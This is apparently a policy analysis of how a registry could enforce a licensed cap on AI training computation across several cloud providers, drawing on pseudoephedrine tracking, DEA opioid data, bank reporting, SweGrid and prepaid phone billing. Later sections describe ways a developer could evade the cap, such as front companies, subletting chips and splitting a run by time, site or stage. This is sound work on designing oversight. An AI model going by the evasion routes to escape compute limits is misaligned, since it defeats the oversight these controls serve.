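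Customs can undo a mistake in more ways than an authority that licenses computing power could. Under its rules, BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order a ship to bring the goods back. A licence obtained with false statements is void from the day of issue. The computing authority could void a developer's licence in the same way, but the computation would already have been done. It could only order the developer to delete the trained model, or forbid its release, and it could not be sure that no copy remained.

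The Bureau also sets quantity limits for goods but not for software or technology, which covers designs and technical know-how. There is little point in counting copies of a program, because a buyer who has one gains little from a second. A licence might still count down computation, which is more like fuel, since every additional FLOP takes chip time and can improve the model.

Lastly, an export licence normally belongs to the seller, whereas a computation licence would belong to the developer, who is the buyer. The Bureau has recently tried giving the licence to the buyer, with chip factories in China. Three companies there, Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK Hynix Semiconductor (China), lost a standing approval to receive American equipment at the end of 2025. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026) describes a replacement in which the factory holds the licence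 and presents it to any company that exports to the factory. Each seller knows what it has shipped to the factory, but not what the others have shipped.

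## What happens when a buyer with a limit can go to many sellers?

A seller that knows only its own sales cannot enforce a limit on a buyer who also shops elsewhere. The United States has dealt with this problem in three markets, with different results.

| | Cold medicine | Opioids | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A pharmacy's customer | A pharmacy, hospital or doctor | A bank's customer |
| Limit | 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month | No fixed amount, but sellers look for unusual orders | None, but banks report more than $10,000 in a day |
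| Check | Before the sale | Before the sale, with figures that may be months old | After the transaction |
| What sellers learn about one another | Whether the customer's purchases elsewhere rule out this sale | How many suppliers the customer has, and how much it bought | Whatever another bank chooses to share about a suspicion |
| Evasion that remains | Recruited buyers and false names | Recent orders and separate registrations | Small deposits at several banks |

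### Cold medicine and NPLEx

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose but is also the main ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. A 2006 federal law set the limits in the table and made pharmacies check each customer's identity and record the sale in a logbook. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), police looking for people who had bought more than the limit had to go from shop to shop and read the logbooks.

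The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) combines the logbooks. Before completing a sale, the pharmacy enters the purchase, and the system checks it against what the same person has bought elsewhere. If the sale would break a limit, the pharmacy receives an instruction to refuse it. Staff can override the refusal if, for example, the customer threatens them. The law published by the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2025) lets a pharmacy keep a written log when the system fails, so sales during a breakdown go ahead without a check on purchases at other shops.

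In 2011, the 11 states using NPLEx recorded 15.5 million purchases and 435,000 blocked sales. In the first seven months of 2012, the 17 states then using it recorded 18.7 million purchases and 500,000 blocked sales. In both periods the system blocked just under 3% of attempted purchases, including some by buyers who were too young or had been convicted of making methamphetamine.

The system has grown since then. CHPA (2025), the trade association for the manufacturers that fund the system, says that 38 states require its use and that it blocked the sale of nearly 2 million boxes in 2024. Equifax estimates that the system tracks 80% of the country's pseudoephedrine sales. The count of blocked boxes covers attempts to buy too much under one name, but not purchases that people split across several names.

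GAO found that electronic tracking helped enforce the limits but did not reduce the number of drug laboratories. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, including finds of equipment and dumped waste. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007, after the first sales limits, then rose above 15,000 in 2010. The combined total for Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, which had tracked sales electronically the longest, rose from 1,027 in 2007 to 5,090 in 2011.

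One reason was a new way of making small amounts of the drug in a plastic bottle. The other was *smurfing*, in which a drug maker recruits people to buy the legal maximum at several pharmacies and then pools what they bought. Recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

Some smurfs also used false names. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity documents over nine months to buy 664 grams. NPLEx blocked one purchase, of 2.4 grams. Eight people could have bought 648 grams in that time under their own names without exceeding the monthly limit, so the false names may have been more useful for hiding the buyers' identities than for getting more medicine.

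Police also lost some leads when sales were blocked. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them. Each excessive purchase was an offence that police could use to get a search warrant. After the two states moved to NPLEx, officers said that investigations took longer because the people they were looking for no longer broke the purchase limit. Police could still put a named suspect on a watch list. In one case, an alert about a purchase led a Tennessee task force to someone who was supplying a drug maker in Mississippi.

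### What later evaluations found

The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2013) found that laboratory numbers in four states with several years of electronic tracking followed much the same trend as in other states with many laboratories. The *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014) updated the figures. Tennessee began using NPLEx in January 2012, and its own count of incidents rose from 1,687 in 2011 to 1,811 in 2012. The table gives federal counts for some of the other states that Mattson compared.

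| State | Controls by 2012 | Incidents in 2010 | Incidents in 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | NPLEx | 720 | 299 | −58% |
| Missouri | NPLEx | 1,998 | 2,019 | +1% |
| Indiana | NPLEx | 1,260 | 1,707 | +35% |
| Arkansas | Another blocking system, with stricter checks on buyers | 825 | 118 | −86% |
| Mississippi | Prescription only | 937 | 250 | −73% |
| Ohio | No statewide tracking | 387 | 715 | +85% |

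Mattson considered the effect of the controls inconclusive. States often had several controls at once, and the counts depended on what the police reported.

The falls in Arkansas and Mississippi are still interesting because both states did more than add up purchases. From 2011, Arkansas generally required a local identity document, and pharmacists had to decide whether each customer had a medical need. Mississippi required a prescription until 2021, when it allowed sales without one again and adopted NPLEx. Oregon also required a prescription. In GAO's statistical model, Oregon's requirement was associated with a fall of over 90% in the rate of incidents, although two earlier studies had not found such an effect.

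Buyers could also go where the rules did not apply. *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* estimated that state laws limiting these medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. It found signs that producers got their ingredients from neighbouring states without such laws, and no evidence that people used less of the drug.

### Opioids and the distributor's lookup tool

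Distributors sell opioids to pharmacies, hospitals and doctors, and must report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the law, these include orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, but each distributor chooses its own way to measure this, so a pharmacy has no fixed allowance to use up.

GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) examined how DEA used the data it collected from the industry. A distributor could compare a pharmacy's order with its own earlier sales to that pharmacy, but did not know what other distributors had sold to it. DEA could see all the sales because distributors reported them to its database, ARCOS. GAO notes that a pharmacy may have good reasons to use several suppliers, such as protecting itself against shortages.

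In February 2018, DEA gave distributors a tool that showed how many competitors had sold a particular drug to a given customer in the previous six months (DEA, 2018). LexBlog's *DEA Gives Wholesalers Access to Some ARCOS Data But Not Quantities Purchased* (2018) noted that the industry had also asked for the amounts sold. DEA added them a year later, without the suppliers' names, after Congress required it to share the totals.

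Training slides from DEA (2025) describe the current version. The distributor enters the customer's registration number and chooses a drug. It then sees the number of suppliers and the total amount ordered over a rolling six-month period. The slides also list "using numerous distributors" as a warning sign.

A distributor can look up a customer before shipping an order, but the figures may be out of date. Companies report their sales to ARCOS every month or every quarter, and each report is due on the 15th of the following month. If the three cloud providers followed this schedule for a training run that began on 1 January, the developer would have used more than 90% of its cap by the time the January reports were due. Quarterly reports would not be due until eight weeks after the run ended.

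In the first versions of the tool, a distributor that supplied thousands of pharmacies also had to look them up one at a time. The tool counted each of a distributor's warehouses as a separate supplier, because each had its own registration number. A registry for computation could have a similar problem if it treated every data centre as a different provider. GAO says that by May 2021 DEA had dealt with all the limitations it identified.

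There is little evidence on whether the tool reduces *diversion*, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. In 2020, an industry association and two distributors told GAO that the tool was a step in the right direction. GAO found that DEA counted activities such as fines and completed investigations, but had no targets for judging whether its data were reducing diversion. DEA later satisfied GAO's recommendation to set such targets. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* found that DEA did not collect enough data to detect diversion promptly.

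Faster information might have helped less here than it would with a computation cap. A pharmacy association representative told GAO that stopping a single order would rarely make much difference to public health, and that trends over time mattered more. With a cap, however, the last few days' computation can determine whether the developer has broken its licence.

Registration numbers also don't show which pharmacies the same person controls. Someone who controlled three could order through each, and a distributor that looked up one would not see the other two.

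### Cash and section 314(b)

Banks send their cash reports to the Treasury after the transaction, and the customer can go on depositing cash. Someone who pays $9,000 into each of three banks has deposited $27,000 without triggering a report. Structuring deposits like this to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally, but no single bank can see all the deposits.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks voluntarily share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest it as a model for the platform on which cloud providers would share information. They describe banks sharing key indicators to recognise suspicious patterns across separate networks.

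This would not be enough to enforce a cap. Provider A would first need some reason to ask about the developer, but a third of a licensed training run looks like ordinary business. Even if all three providers shared their records, they would also need an up-to-date total and a rule for which of them had to stop.

The arrangement would be more useful for finding customers that are secretly working together. If two companies rented chips from different providers but shared a director, an address and a source of payment, neither provider would see the connection in its own records, and a registry that held only licence numbers and FLOP wouldn't show it either.

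Cloud providers are competitors, so they would need to know what they could legally tell one another. Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on sharing information under antitrust law. Similarly, DEA feared that distributors would use more detailed data from its lookup tool to learn about their competitors' contracts with pharmacies.

With three cloud companies, leaving out the sellers' names would not stop one provider from learning another's sales. If only A and B served the developer, A could subtract its own sales from the total and learn exactly how much B had sold. NPLEx is a better model because a pharmacy only needs to know whether it can complete the sale.

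### One balance for each name

NPLEx is the only one of the three systems that checks a common limit before each sale, so a person can't use one identity to buy the monthly maximum at two participating pharmacies. Smurfing survived because the limit applied to each name, and a meth maker could still collect medicine bought under many names.

A registry for computation would have the same strength and weakness. If the developer had used up its licence at providers A and B, the registry could tell provider C to refuse any more work. But if the developer controlled a second company with its own licence, the registry would keep separate totals for the two companies, and neither would appear to have exceeded its limit.

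The developer might not even need a second licence. Suppose only customers using more than 10^25 FLOP needed one. Eleven front companies, each staying below that amount, could buy 10^26 FLOP between them. Each would need about 6.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost nearly $13 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would force the developer to use more than 100 companies, but providers would have to check many more honest customers.

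The developer might not be able to use computation bought under so many names to train one model, which is a separate technical problem. Smurfs, who buy cold medicine from several pharmacies to get around purchase limits, don't have this problem because they can put medicine from different boxes into the same bottle.

### A handful of very large customers

The comparison with cold medicine is too pessimistic about investigating buyers. NPLEx handled about 88,000 purchases a day in early 2012, so nobody could investigate every buyer. A provider would have far fewer customers spending $13 million on AI chips, and could reasonably ask each company who owned it and what it planned to do.

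Avellar and Grunewald describe such a check for chip buyers, in which the seller would collect the names of parent companies, subsidiaries, executives and major shareholders and compare them with government lists. A similar check on cloud customers could help the authority give one balance to a whole corporate group. Avellar and Grunewald warn that complicated ownership structures can defeat automated checks if the data are incomplete or out of date. They see the check as a screen before the sale, not a way to monitor a customer afterwards, so the authority would have to repeat it if a company changed hands.

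A small number of licences would also make refusals more informative. Many of the half a million blocked purchases of cold medicine may have been innocent mistakes, but the authority could investigate every case in which a licensed developer tried to use more computation than it had left. It might even learn more from these attempts than from the final balance, so the registry should record refusals.

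The DEA treats a customer with many distributors as a possible risk, but a large AI developer may need several providers because no single one has enough chips. Using several providers would therefore be weak evidence that the developer was trying to exceed its cap.

Before granting a licence, an official could examine the developer's application and decide how much computation it needs, instead of giving the same allowance to anyone who can prove their identity. That should make extra licences harder to obtain, but it would not affect front companies too small to need one.

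However, large customers can also afford better disguises than smurfs. Setting up a company costs little compared with a $13 million bill for chips, and the developer could buy an existing business with a believable need for them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, but they expect this to fail against a sophisticated buyer that acquires such a business.

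The hardest case would be a genuine, independent company that agreed to do some of the developer's work. It would pass an ownership check because it had told the truth about who owned it, just as someone who buys pseudoephedrine for a drug maker can show a real identity card. The law can punish that buyer, and the authority would similarly have to make both companies responsible for declaring their arrangement. The authority would also need evidence of where the results of the computation went, which a balance cannot provide.

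## How can several cloud providers draw on one cap without overspending it?

NPLEx checks a customer's purchases once, before the pharmacy completes the sale. A training run uses up the cap continuously for weeks, so there is no single point at which to check it. The registry therefore needs a rule for how much computation a provider may perform before it has to report or ask for more.

Providers could report their use afterwards, or the authority could give each of them a fixed share of the cap. Providers could also reserve computation before running it, either a day at a time or in small amounts that they keep renewing.

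### Reporting after use

In the simplest design, each provider adds up the developer's computation at the end of every period and sends the total to the registry. When the combined drawdown reaches the cap, the registry tells all three providers to stop.

Until a report arrives, the registry has no record of the work done since the last one. Just before the report that takes the drawdown past the cap, the recorded total is still below the cap. Each provider's unrecorded work is at most its rate of computation multiplied by the delay. If all the providers have the same delay, then:

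Overspend ≤ (rate of A + rate of B + rate of C) × delay

In the example, the three rates add up to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The delay should include the time between reports, the time to prepare a report and the time to stop the chips, but the table counts only the time between reports. Its last column shows the overspend if the run starts at the beginning of a reporting period. This is below the maximum because the developer reaches the cap partway through a later period.

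| Reports | Maximum overspend (FLOP) | Share of the cap | Overspend in the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 3.7 × 10^26 | 370% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Monthly | 6.2 × 10^25 | 62% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Daily | 2.05 × 10^24 | 2% | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| Hourly | 8.5 × 10^22 | 0.09% | 6.1 × 10^22 |

The twice-yearly interval is the one that Avellar and Grunewald propose for their audits.

The registry could prevent an overspend by stopping the run whenever the next period's work might not fit within the balance. With daily reports, it would stop the run after day 48, when 98% of the cap had been used. With monthly reports, it would stop the run after day 30, when 62% had been used, and with twice-yearly reports, it could never let the run start.

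Even if A and B reported every hour, C alone could add 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP to the overspend if it reported every month. The formula also requires each provider's highest possible rate. A developer that doubled its chips just before the cap ran out would double the maximum overspend, so providers would have to tell the registry before adding chips.

### A fixed share for each provider

The authority could instead divide the cap at the start, giving each provider 3.33 × 10^25 FLOP. Each one would count down its own share and stop at zero. Late reports could not cause an overspend, because no provider would need to know what the others had used.

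This works well until something changes. Suppose a fire closes provider C's data centre on day 20. C still has about 2 × 10^25 FLOP unspent, a fifth of the cap, which A and B cannot use. The registry could move the remainder to them, but only after C had stopped work and reported its final total. If C had merely lost its connection, its chips might still be running, and moving its share would let the developer spend the same FLOP twice.

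### Reserving a day's computation

With reservations, the balance stays in one place and a provider takes only what it is about to use. A day at provider A would go like this:

1. Provider A asks the registry for 6.84 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for a day at 40% utilisation.
2. The registry checks the request against the balance and sets the amount aside. It handles one request at a time, so B cannot reserve the same FLOP.
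3. Provider A runs the developer's work, and stops it if it reaches the reserved amount.
4. At the end of the day, A reports what the developer used. If utilisation was only 35%, that is 5.98 × 10^23 FLOP.
5. The registry adds this amount to the drawdown and returns the other 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP to the balance.

The three providers' reservations set aside 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2% of the cap, at any time. The developer will use most of that, so little of it is wasted. But utilisation can be higher than expected. If it might reach 60%, each provider would need to reserve 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid stopping before the end of the day, and the three reservations would total about 3% of the cap.

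The reservations cause problems mainly when the cap is nearly used up. After 48 days, the balance is 1.56 × 10^24 FLOP, which is not enough for all three providers to run for a full day. If A and B ask first and each receive a full day, C gets less than seven hours. All three are training the same model, so A and B may be unable to do useful work once C stops. If the registry cut every request by the same percentage, as the European Union does with tariff quotas, all three could run for about 18 hours.

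### Small reservations that renew

Each provider could reserve enough of the cap for one hour of work at a time. Each reservation would be 2.85 × 10^22 FLOP, and the three providers' reservations together would take up less than 0.1% of the cap. Before its hour ran out, a provider would send one message to report its recent use and request the next hour's reservation. The three providers would send a total of 72 of these messages a day.

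Reservations can also change size during the run. Providers could reserve a day at a time for the first 46 days, when the run is not yet close to the cap, and switch to hourly reservations for the last 5% of the cap.

In principle, the chips could enforce a reservation themselves. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a tamper-proof limit that halts a chip after a set number of operations. This would stop a provider from exceeding its reservation, but like other on-chip metering, it still needs research and development.

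### When the registry is unreachable

Small reservations save little of the cap compared with large ones, and they leave providers more exposed to a breakdown.

| Design | What the provider does during an outage | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reports after use | Keeps working and stores its reports | Possible overspend grows by 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP an hour |
| Fixed shares | Keeps working until its share runs out | None |
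| One-day reservations | Keeps working for up to 24 hours, then stops | None |
| Hourly reservations | Keeps working for up to an hour, then stops | None |

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 60,000 idle chips would cost a developer $120,000 an hour, and the developer would object strongly to losing that money because another party's computer had failed.

A provider can protect itself against an outage by renewing its reservation early. If it renews a one-day reservation when half of it remains, it always has at least 12 hours of work reserved. The three providers would then hold up to about 3% of the cap. The registry could also approve an emergency allowance in advance, perhaps one day's work for each provider, which providers could use only during an outage and would report afterwards.

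A backup copy of the registry would make outages less common, but if the two copies lost contact and both granted reservations from the same balance, the developer could spend that balance twice. Only one copy should therefore be able to grant reservations at a time.

### SweGrid's shared research quota

Swedish universities faced a similar problem when they linked six computing centres into a network called SweGrid. A national committee gave each research project a monthly allowance of hours, which researchers could use at any centre. In *A Coordinated Accounting Solution for SweGrid*, Elmroth, Gardfjäll and colleagues (2003) wanted to stop a researcher with 1,000 credits from starting six 1,000-credit jobs at different centres at once.

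The designers of the SweGrid Accounting System (SGAS) considered fixed shares and a bank that the centres would update only from time to time, but chose an online bank with reservations. When a researcher submitted a job, the centre would place a hold on the project's account, based on the researcher's estimate of how long the job would take. If the job had to wait in a queue, the centre could extend the hold. Once the job finished, the bank would charge for the actual time and release the rest. *Accounting and Billing for Federated Cloud Infrastructures*, a later paper by Elmroth, Galán Márquez and colleagues, explains that in the finished system each centre decided whether to abort a job that used more than its estimate.

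Cloud providers should find it easier to choose the size of a reservation than researchers do, because a researcher has to guess how long an untested program will run. Egan and Heim point out that developers usually request thousands of chips in advance and negotiate the price with a sales team, so Provider A would know how many chips the developer was going to use each day.

The 2003 draft was lenient about failures. If a centre crashed after placing a hold, the hold would expire and the credits would return to the account, so a crash couldn't lock up a project's credits permanently. If the bank was unreachable, centres would accept jobs anyway, store the charges and send them later. A researcher worried about overspending could ask a centre not to run the job without the bank's approval.

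Those choices suit a research quota, where an overspend mostly means that another project waits longer. Before SweGrid, some centres enforced their limits even less strictly. The Linköping centre lowered the priority of national projects that had used up their hours. The Stockholm centre only emailed researchers whose use differed noticeably from their allocation, because it had concluded that enforcing the limits would not get more work out of the machines.

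If provider A reserves a day's work and then stops reporting, its chips may have done all of that work, so the registry should count the expired reservation as used until A reports otherwise. Providers should stop work under the licence when they have no valid reservation.

### Starting linked jobs together

Elmroth and colleagues also recognized the difficulty with jobs that have to run together. In their example, a researcher submits ten linked jobs to different centres. Nine start, the tenth fails for lack of credits, and the nine use up computing time while they wait for it. Elmroth and colleagues suggested that each centre could place its hold and then wait for a signal that all the others had succeeded, or the coordinating software could obtain all the holds before submitting any jobs.

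The registry could apply the second remedy to a training run spread across three providers. The developer would ask for one combined reservation, and the registry would grant either all three parts or none. It could also offer all three a shorter period, as on the last day of the example.

The draft describes two versions that differ in how much control a centre has over a project's account. In the simpler version, a submitted job carries credentials that let the centre act for the researcher, so nothing protects the account from a dishonest centre. In the stricter version, the bank places a hold only if the researcher and the centre have both signed a contract stating the price and expected running time.

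A computation registry would need something like that contract. Without one, a provider could reserve against the wrong licence by mistake and stop another company's training run. The developer's signature on each reservation, or on a schedule covering the whole run, would limit what each provider could take.

### How well SGAS worked

Sandholm, Gardfjäll and colleagues used simulated streams of reservations to argue that the design was feasible (*An OGSA-Based Accounting System for Allocation Enforcement across HPC Centers*). The six centres were installing it at the time. Gardfjäll, Elmroth and colleagues (2008) then measured its response times and how many requests it could handle on a test network (*Scalable Grid‐wide capacity allocation with the SweGrid Accounting System (SGAS)*). They concluded that checking quotas did not limit how many jobs the submission software could process. They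 also spread the bank's work over several machines so that the system could grow.

Speed should matter even less for a computation registry. If 100 developers each used ten providers that renewed every hour, the registry would receive 24,000 requests a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. NPLEx handled more than three times that many a day in 2012.

SGAS spread to other countries, but perhaps not as a way to enforce limits. In *A Nordic accounting system for Grid & HPC systems* (2016), NeIC, which coordinates computing infrastructure for Nordic researchers, lists users in Sweden, Norway and Finland who depended on SGAS to report their use of processors and storage. NeIC's *SGAS* describes the suite as a usage log and a reporting tool, and does not mention the bank. The system could run without the bank where nobody needed to enforce quotas in real time, so the Swedish experience is better evidence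 for shared reporting than for long-term enforcement.

### Prepaid phone credit

Mobile networks use small, renewable reservations for prepaid customers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the procedure in RFC 8506, a 2019 update of an earlier standard.

Suppose a customer has enough credit for 100 megabytes of data. When the customer goes online, the network equipment requests credit from a central server, which reserves perhaps 10 megabytes for a limited time. Before those run out, the equipment reports usage and requests more. If the customer also starts a paid call, the server can reserve credit for it only from what remains in the account.

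When the server grants the last of the credit, it labels that grant final. Once the customer has used it up, the equipment can end the service, send the customer to a page for buying more credit, or restrict the customer to certain services. A registry could likewise have the provider stop the chips, direct the developer to apply for a larger cap, or allow only exempt work such as testing the finished model.

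RFC 8506 also lets the operator decide in advance what happens if the server doesn't answer. By default, the equipment ends the service, but it can instead continue without approval, or try a backup server and end the service if that fails too. The recommended wait for an answer is ten seconds, but a cloud provider could keep trying for hours if it asked well before its reservation ran out.

RFC 8506 specifies messages and rules but gives no performance measurements. A phone company also has a stronger reason than a cloud provider to count accurately. The phone company gives away any data it fails to count, whereas a cloud provider bills by the hour and so loses no revenue by miscounting FLOP.

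### What a usage record should contain

All of these designs depend on providers describing their use in the same way. The table shows a record that provider A might send after the first day.

| Field | Provider A's first day | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | A-000001 | Recognising duplicates |
| Record type | Charge | Separating charges from corrections and refunds |
| Licence number | L-42 | Finding the right balance |
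| Reservation number | AR-0001 | Settling the right reservation |
| Start and end | Midnight to midnight, universal time | Finding gaps and overlaps |
| Site and operator | Site 1, provider A | Charging for rented chips only once |
| Chips | 20,000 H100s | Checking the hours and the peak rate |
| Accelerator-hours | 480,000 | Comparing the record with the bill |
| Number format | 16-bit | Choosing the peak rate |
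| Utilisation | 40%, measured | Converting hours into FLOP |
| Computation | 6.84 × 10^23 FLOP | Charging the licence |
| Exemption claimed | None | Auditing deductions |
| Signature | Provider A's digital signature | Showing who sent the record |

If the developer used two types of chip or two number formats, provider A would send a separate record for each. Every field in a record also needs a fixed definition. At the Linköping centre, an hour of use meant processor time on one machine and elapsed time on others, so the same number of hours could represent different amounts of work.

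SweGrid's designers kept the bank's balances separate from a log of job details. A computation registry could do the same by collecting only the licence, reservation and record numbers and the FLOP count. Provider A would keep the other fields for auditors, so the registry would learn less about the developer's methods.

Cloud companies already have a common format for bills, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS). An industry group developed it so that customers could compare charges from different suppliers, and several large cloud companies can export their billing data in it. FOCUS has standard columns for account, charging period, region, resource, and the quantity and unit of use, and can also mark corrections to earlier invoices.

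The FOCUS billing format has no standard columns for utilisation, number format or FLOP, because nobody needs them to pay a bill. Customers could put a licence number in the labels they attach to their own resources, but a developer could then remove or change it, so the provider should add the number itself. FOCUS also usually records charges after the use has happened, and it cannot reserve part of a cap. It could supply perhaps half of the usage record, and would help auditors compare reported hours with invoices.

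### Duplicates and corrections

If provider A sends a record and receives no reply, it will probably send the record again. Charging that record twice would wrongly use up 0.7% of the developer's cap. RFC 8506 numbers the requests in each session so that the server can detect a repeat. The registry could use numbered records in the same way and acknowledge a repeat without charging it again. If a record arrived with an old number but different contents, the registry should reject it and ask for an explanation.

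A software fault might put a new record number on an old charge, so checking record numbers will not catch every duplicate. The registry can also compare the hours charged with the number of chips. Provider A's 20,000 chips can supply 480,000 accelerator-hours a day, so two records of that many hours for the same day cannot both be right.

A provider that finds a mistake should leave the original record unchanged and send a correction that refers to it. Auditors could then see what balance the registry showed at any point during the run. Corrections can be large. Suppose the developer trained in an 8-bit format at provider A for ten days, and provider A charged the work at the 16-bit rate and discovered the error on day 45. The recorded balance that evening is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for almost four more days of training. The correction removes 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving enough for about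 ten hours.

If a correction is larger than the balance, the registry should accept it and show a negative balance, because rejecting it would hide the overspend. The authority could then decide who was responsible, since a developer that relied on a provider's mistake has a better excuse than one that caused the mistake.

### Refunds for failed hardware

A billing refund does not always justify crediting FLOP back to the cap. That depends on what the chips did and which operations the licence counts.

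| What happened | Money | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips failed and sat idle | Provider may refund the hours | No charge if measured, a refund if the provider assumed normal utilisation |
| A crash destroyed two hours of work | Provider may refund the hours | Charge stands if the licence counts hardware operations |
| The same crash, under a licence for model operations | Provider may refund the hours | Registry refunds the lost work once the developer repeats it |
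| Provider gave free hours as compensation | No payment | Full charge |

If all three providers lost two hours of work in the crash, the amount in dispute would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 0.2% of the cap, but failures are common in large training runs and a developer might exaggerate them. A provider's fault log should support each refund.

The registry should deduct computing from the cap based on records of use, not payments, because a developer may use hours it didn't pay for. Accounting systems for cloud services often have to record compensation as well as use. For example, a provider might make up for a breakdown by giving the developer 100,000 free accelerator-hours. The invoice would show no cost, but the chips could perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

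### When one provider rents from another

Cloud companies sometimes rent chips from one another to meet demand. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 chips provider A supplies belong to a fourth company, D, which runs them in its own building. The developer buys from A and may not know about D.

D's records show 5,000 chips rented to A, and A's show 20,000 rented to the developer. If both companies report the 5,000 chips, the registry counts them twice and the developer appears to reach its cap on about day 45. If each assumes that the other will report them, the registry doesn't count them. The balance then lasts until day 54, by which time the chips have performed 9% more computation than the cap allows.

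Elmroth and colleagues faced a version of this problem in RESERVOIR, a European research project in which data centres could subcontract work to one another. The system could move a customer's running program to another data centre without notifying the billing component. This made billing easier because the customer paid the first company wherever the program ran. Their proposal focused on the customer's bill and left most of the accounting between data centres for future work. *Distributed usage logging for federated Grids* presents an extension of SGAS for sharing usage logs between linked computing networks, including groups of cloud companies.

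A computation licence could make the company that runs the chips responsible for measuring their use. D would create the usage record, since it can read the chips' counters and A may not be able to. A would have to give D the licence number and part of its reservation before the work began, and any further reseller would have to do the same. The registry could then accept only one charge per chip per hour. D would not need to know the developer's name.

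This rule prevents double counting more reliably than it prevents missed usage. If A never passes on the licence number, D's chips look like ordinary capacity rented by another cloud company. An auditor could find the missing usage by comparing what D sold to A with what A's customers used.

Developers can also sublet chips they have rented. Egan and Heim would have providers look into such arrangements where relevant. If the developer lets another company use some of its chips at provider A, the registry should count that use against the developer's licence unless the other company has its own licence and agrees to have it counted there. Without this rule, a developer could describe part of its own training as another company's work.

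### Warnings before the cap runs out

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of a reporting threshold. If the provider had not finished its identity checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, it would cut off the customer's access.

They expected few customers to finish close to a threshold, because most use either far less computation or far more. A developer under a cap would probably plan to use nearly all of its allowance, so almost every licence would reach both warning levels. The registry would have to send the warnings, because each provider in the example has supplied only a third of the total.

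The 50% warning would come on day 25, a good time to compare the drawdown with the developer's plan and investigate any large difference. The 80% warning would come at the start of day 40, leaving providers nearly ten days to settle old reservations, correct their records and resolve disputes over exemptions. A third warning at 95%, on day 47, could trigger the switch to hourly reservations.

Allowing for measurement errors could bring all these dates forward. If the authority has decided to stop the run at a recorded total of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for this reason, the registry should calculate the warnings from that figure.

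When no balance remains, the registry refuses new reservations, and each provider stops when its current one runs out. The developer needs advance notice, because abruptly stopping 60,000 chips could destroy unsaved work. Labelling the last reservation as final, as in RFC 8506, would let the developer know exactly how much computation it had left to finish a training step and save the model.

The registry should keep the account open after that. Settling the last reservations may return some unused FLOP, which the developer could use in short blocks if all three providers still had chips available. Late corrections could also take the balance below zero. The authority should close the licence only after every provider has sent a final record, including those that rented chips to another provider.

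## Can a developer split a training run so that part of it is never charged?

A developer gains nothing by splitting a run among providers A, B and C if all three charge the same licence. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the developers of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Providers that looked only for large jobs might have missed all 58, but a registry would have added the charges up to the full 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

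Uncharged computation has to happen somewhere that doesn't report to the registry, or under a name that the registry doesn't connect with the licence. It might take place at a provider or in a country outside the scheme, in the developer's own data centre, or at another company that does part of the work. If provider C had never joined, A and B would take 73 days to report the capped 10^26 FLOP together. By then C would have performed another 5 × 10^25, so the developer would have used one and a half times its cap.

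### Splits in time, in space and by stage

A developer can split a run *in time* by training at one provider, saving the model and continuing at another. Billing records show one large job ending and another beginning, and network records show a very large file leaving one site and arriving at the other. A developer might also start from a smaller model that it trained earlier, add parameters and continue training. Ansari lists this among the known loopholes in computation thresholds, and a licence would have to require the developer to state where the starting model came from.

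In a run split *in space*, several sites train the same model at once, so their billing records cover overlapping periods. The sites also have to exchange updates throughout the run, so each site's network records show repeated traffic with the others.

A developer who splits a run *by stage* gives a whole task, such as generating training data, to someone else. The sites don't need to exchange anything while they work. This leaves only a contract, an invoice and a delivered dataset, none of which a cloud provider would see.

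Splitting a training run by stage needs no new technology and could hide a lot of computation. In the example project used earlier to compare counting rules, training the teacher model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and generating data with it took another 10^25. If another company did both and sold the developer only the dataset, computation equal to 40% of the cap would never be reported to the registry. Developers also buy data for ordinary reasons, so a purchase alone would be weak evidence of evasion.

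### How distant sites train one model

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. Distributed training uses several clusters of chips for one run, while decentralised training uses computing power contributed by members of a community. A licensed developer using three providers would be doing distributed training.

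In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site work alone for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, H.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
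4. The system averages these changes and uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

With M sites, the quantity averaged in step 4 is:

Average change = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)

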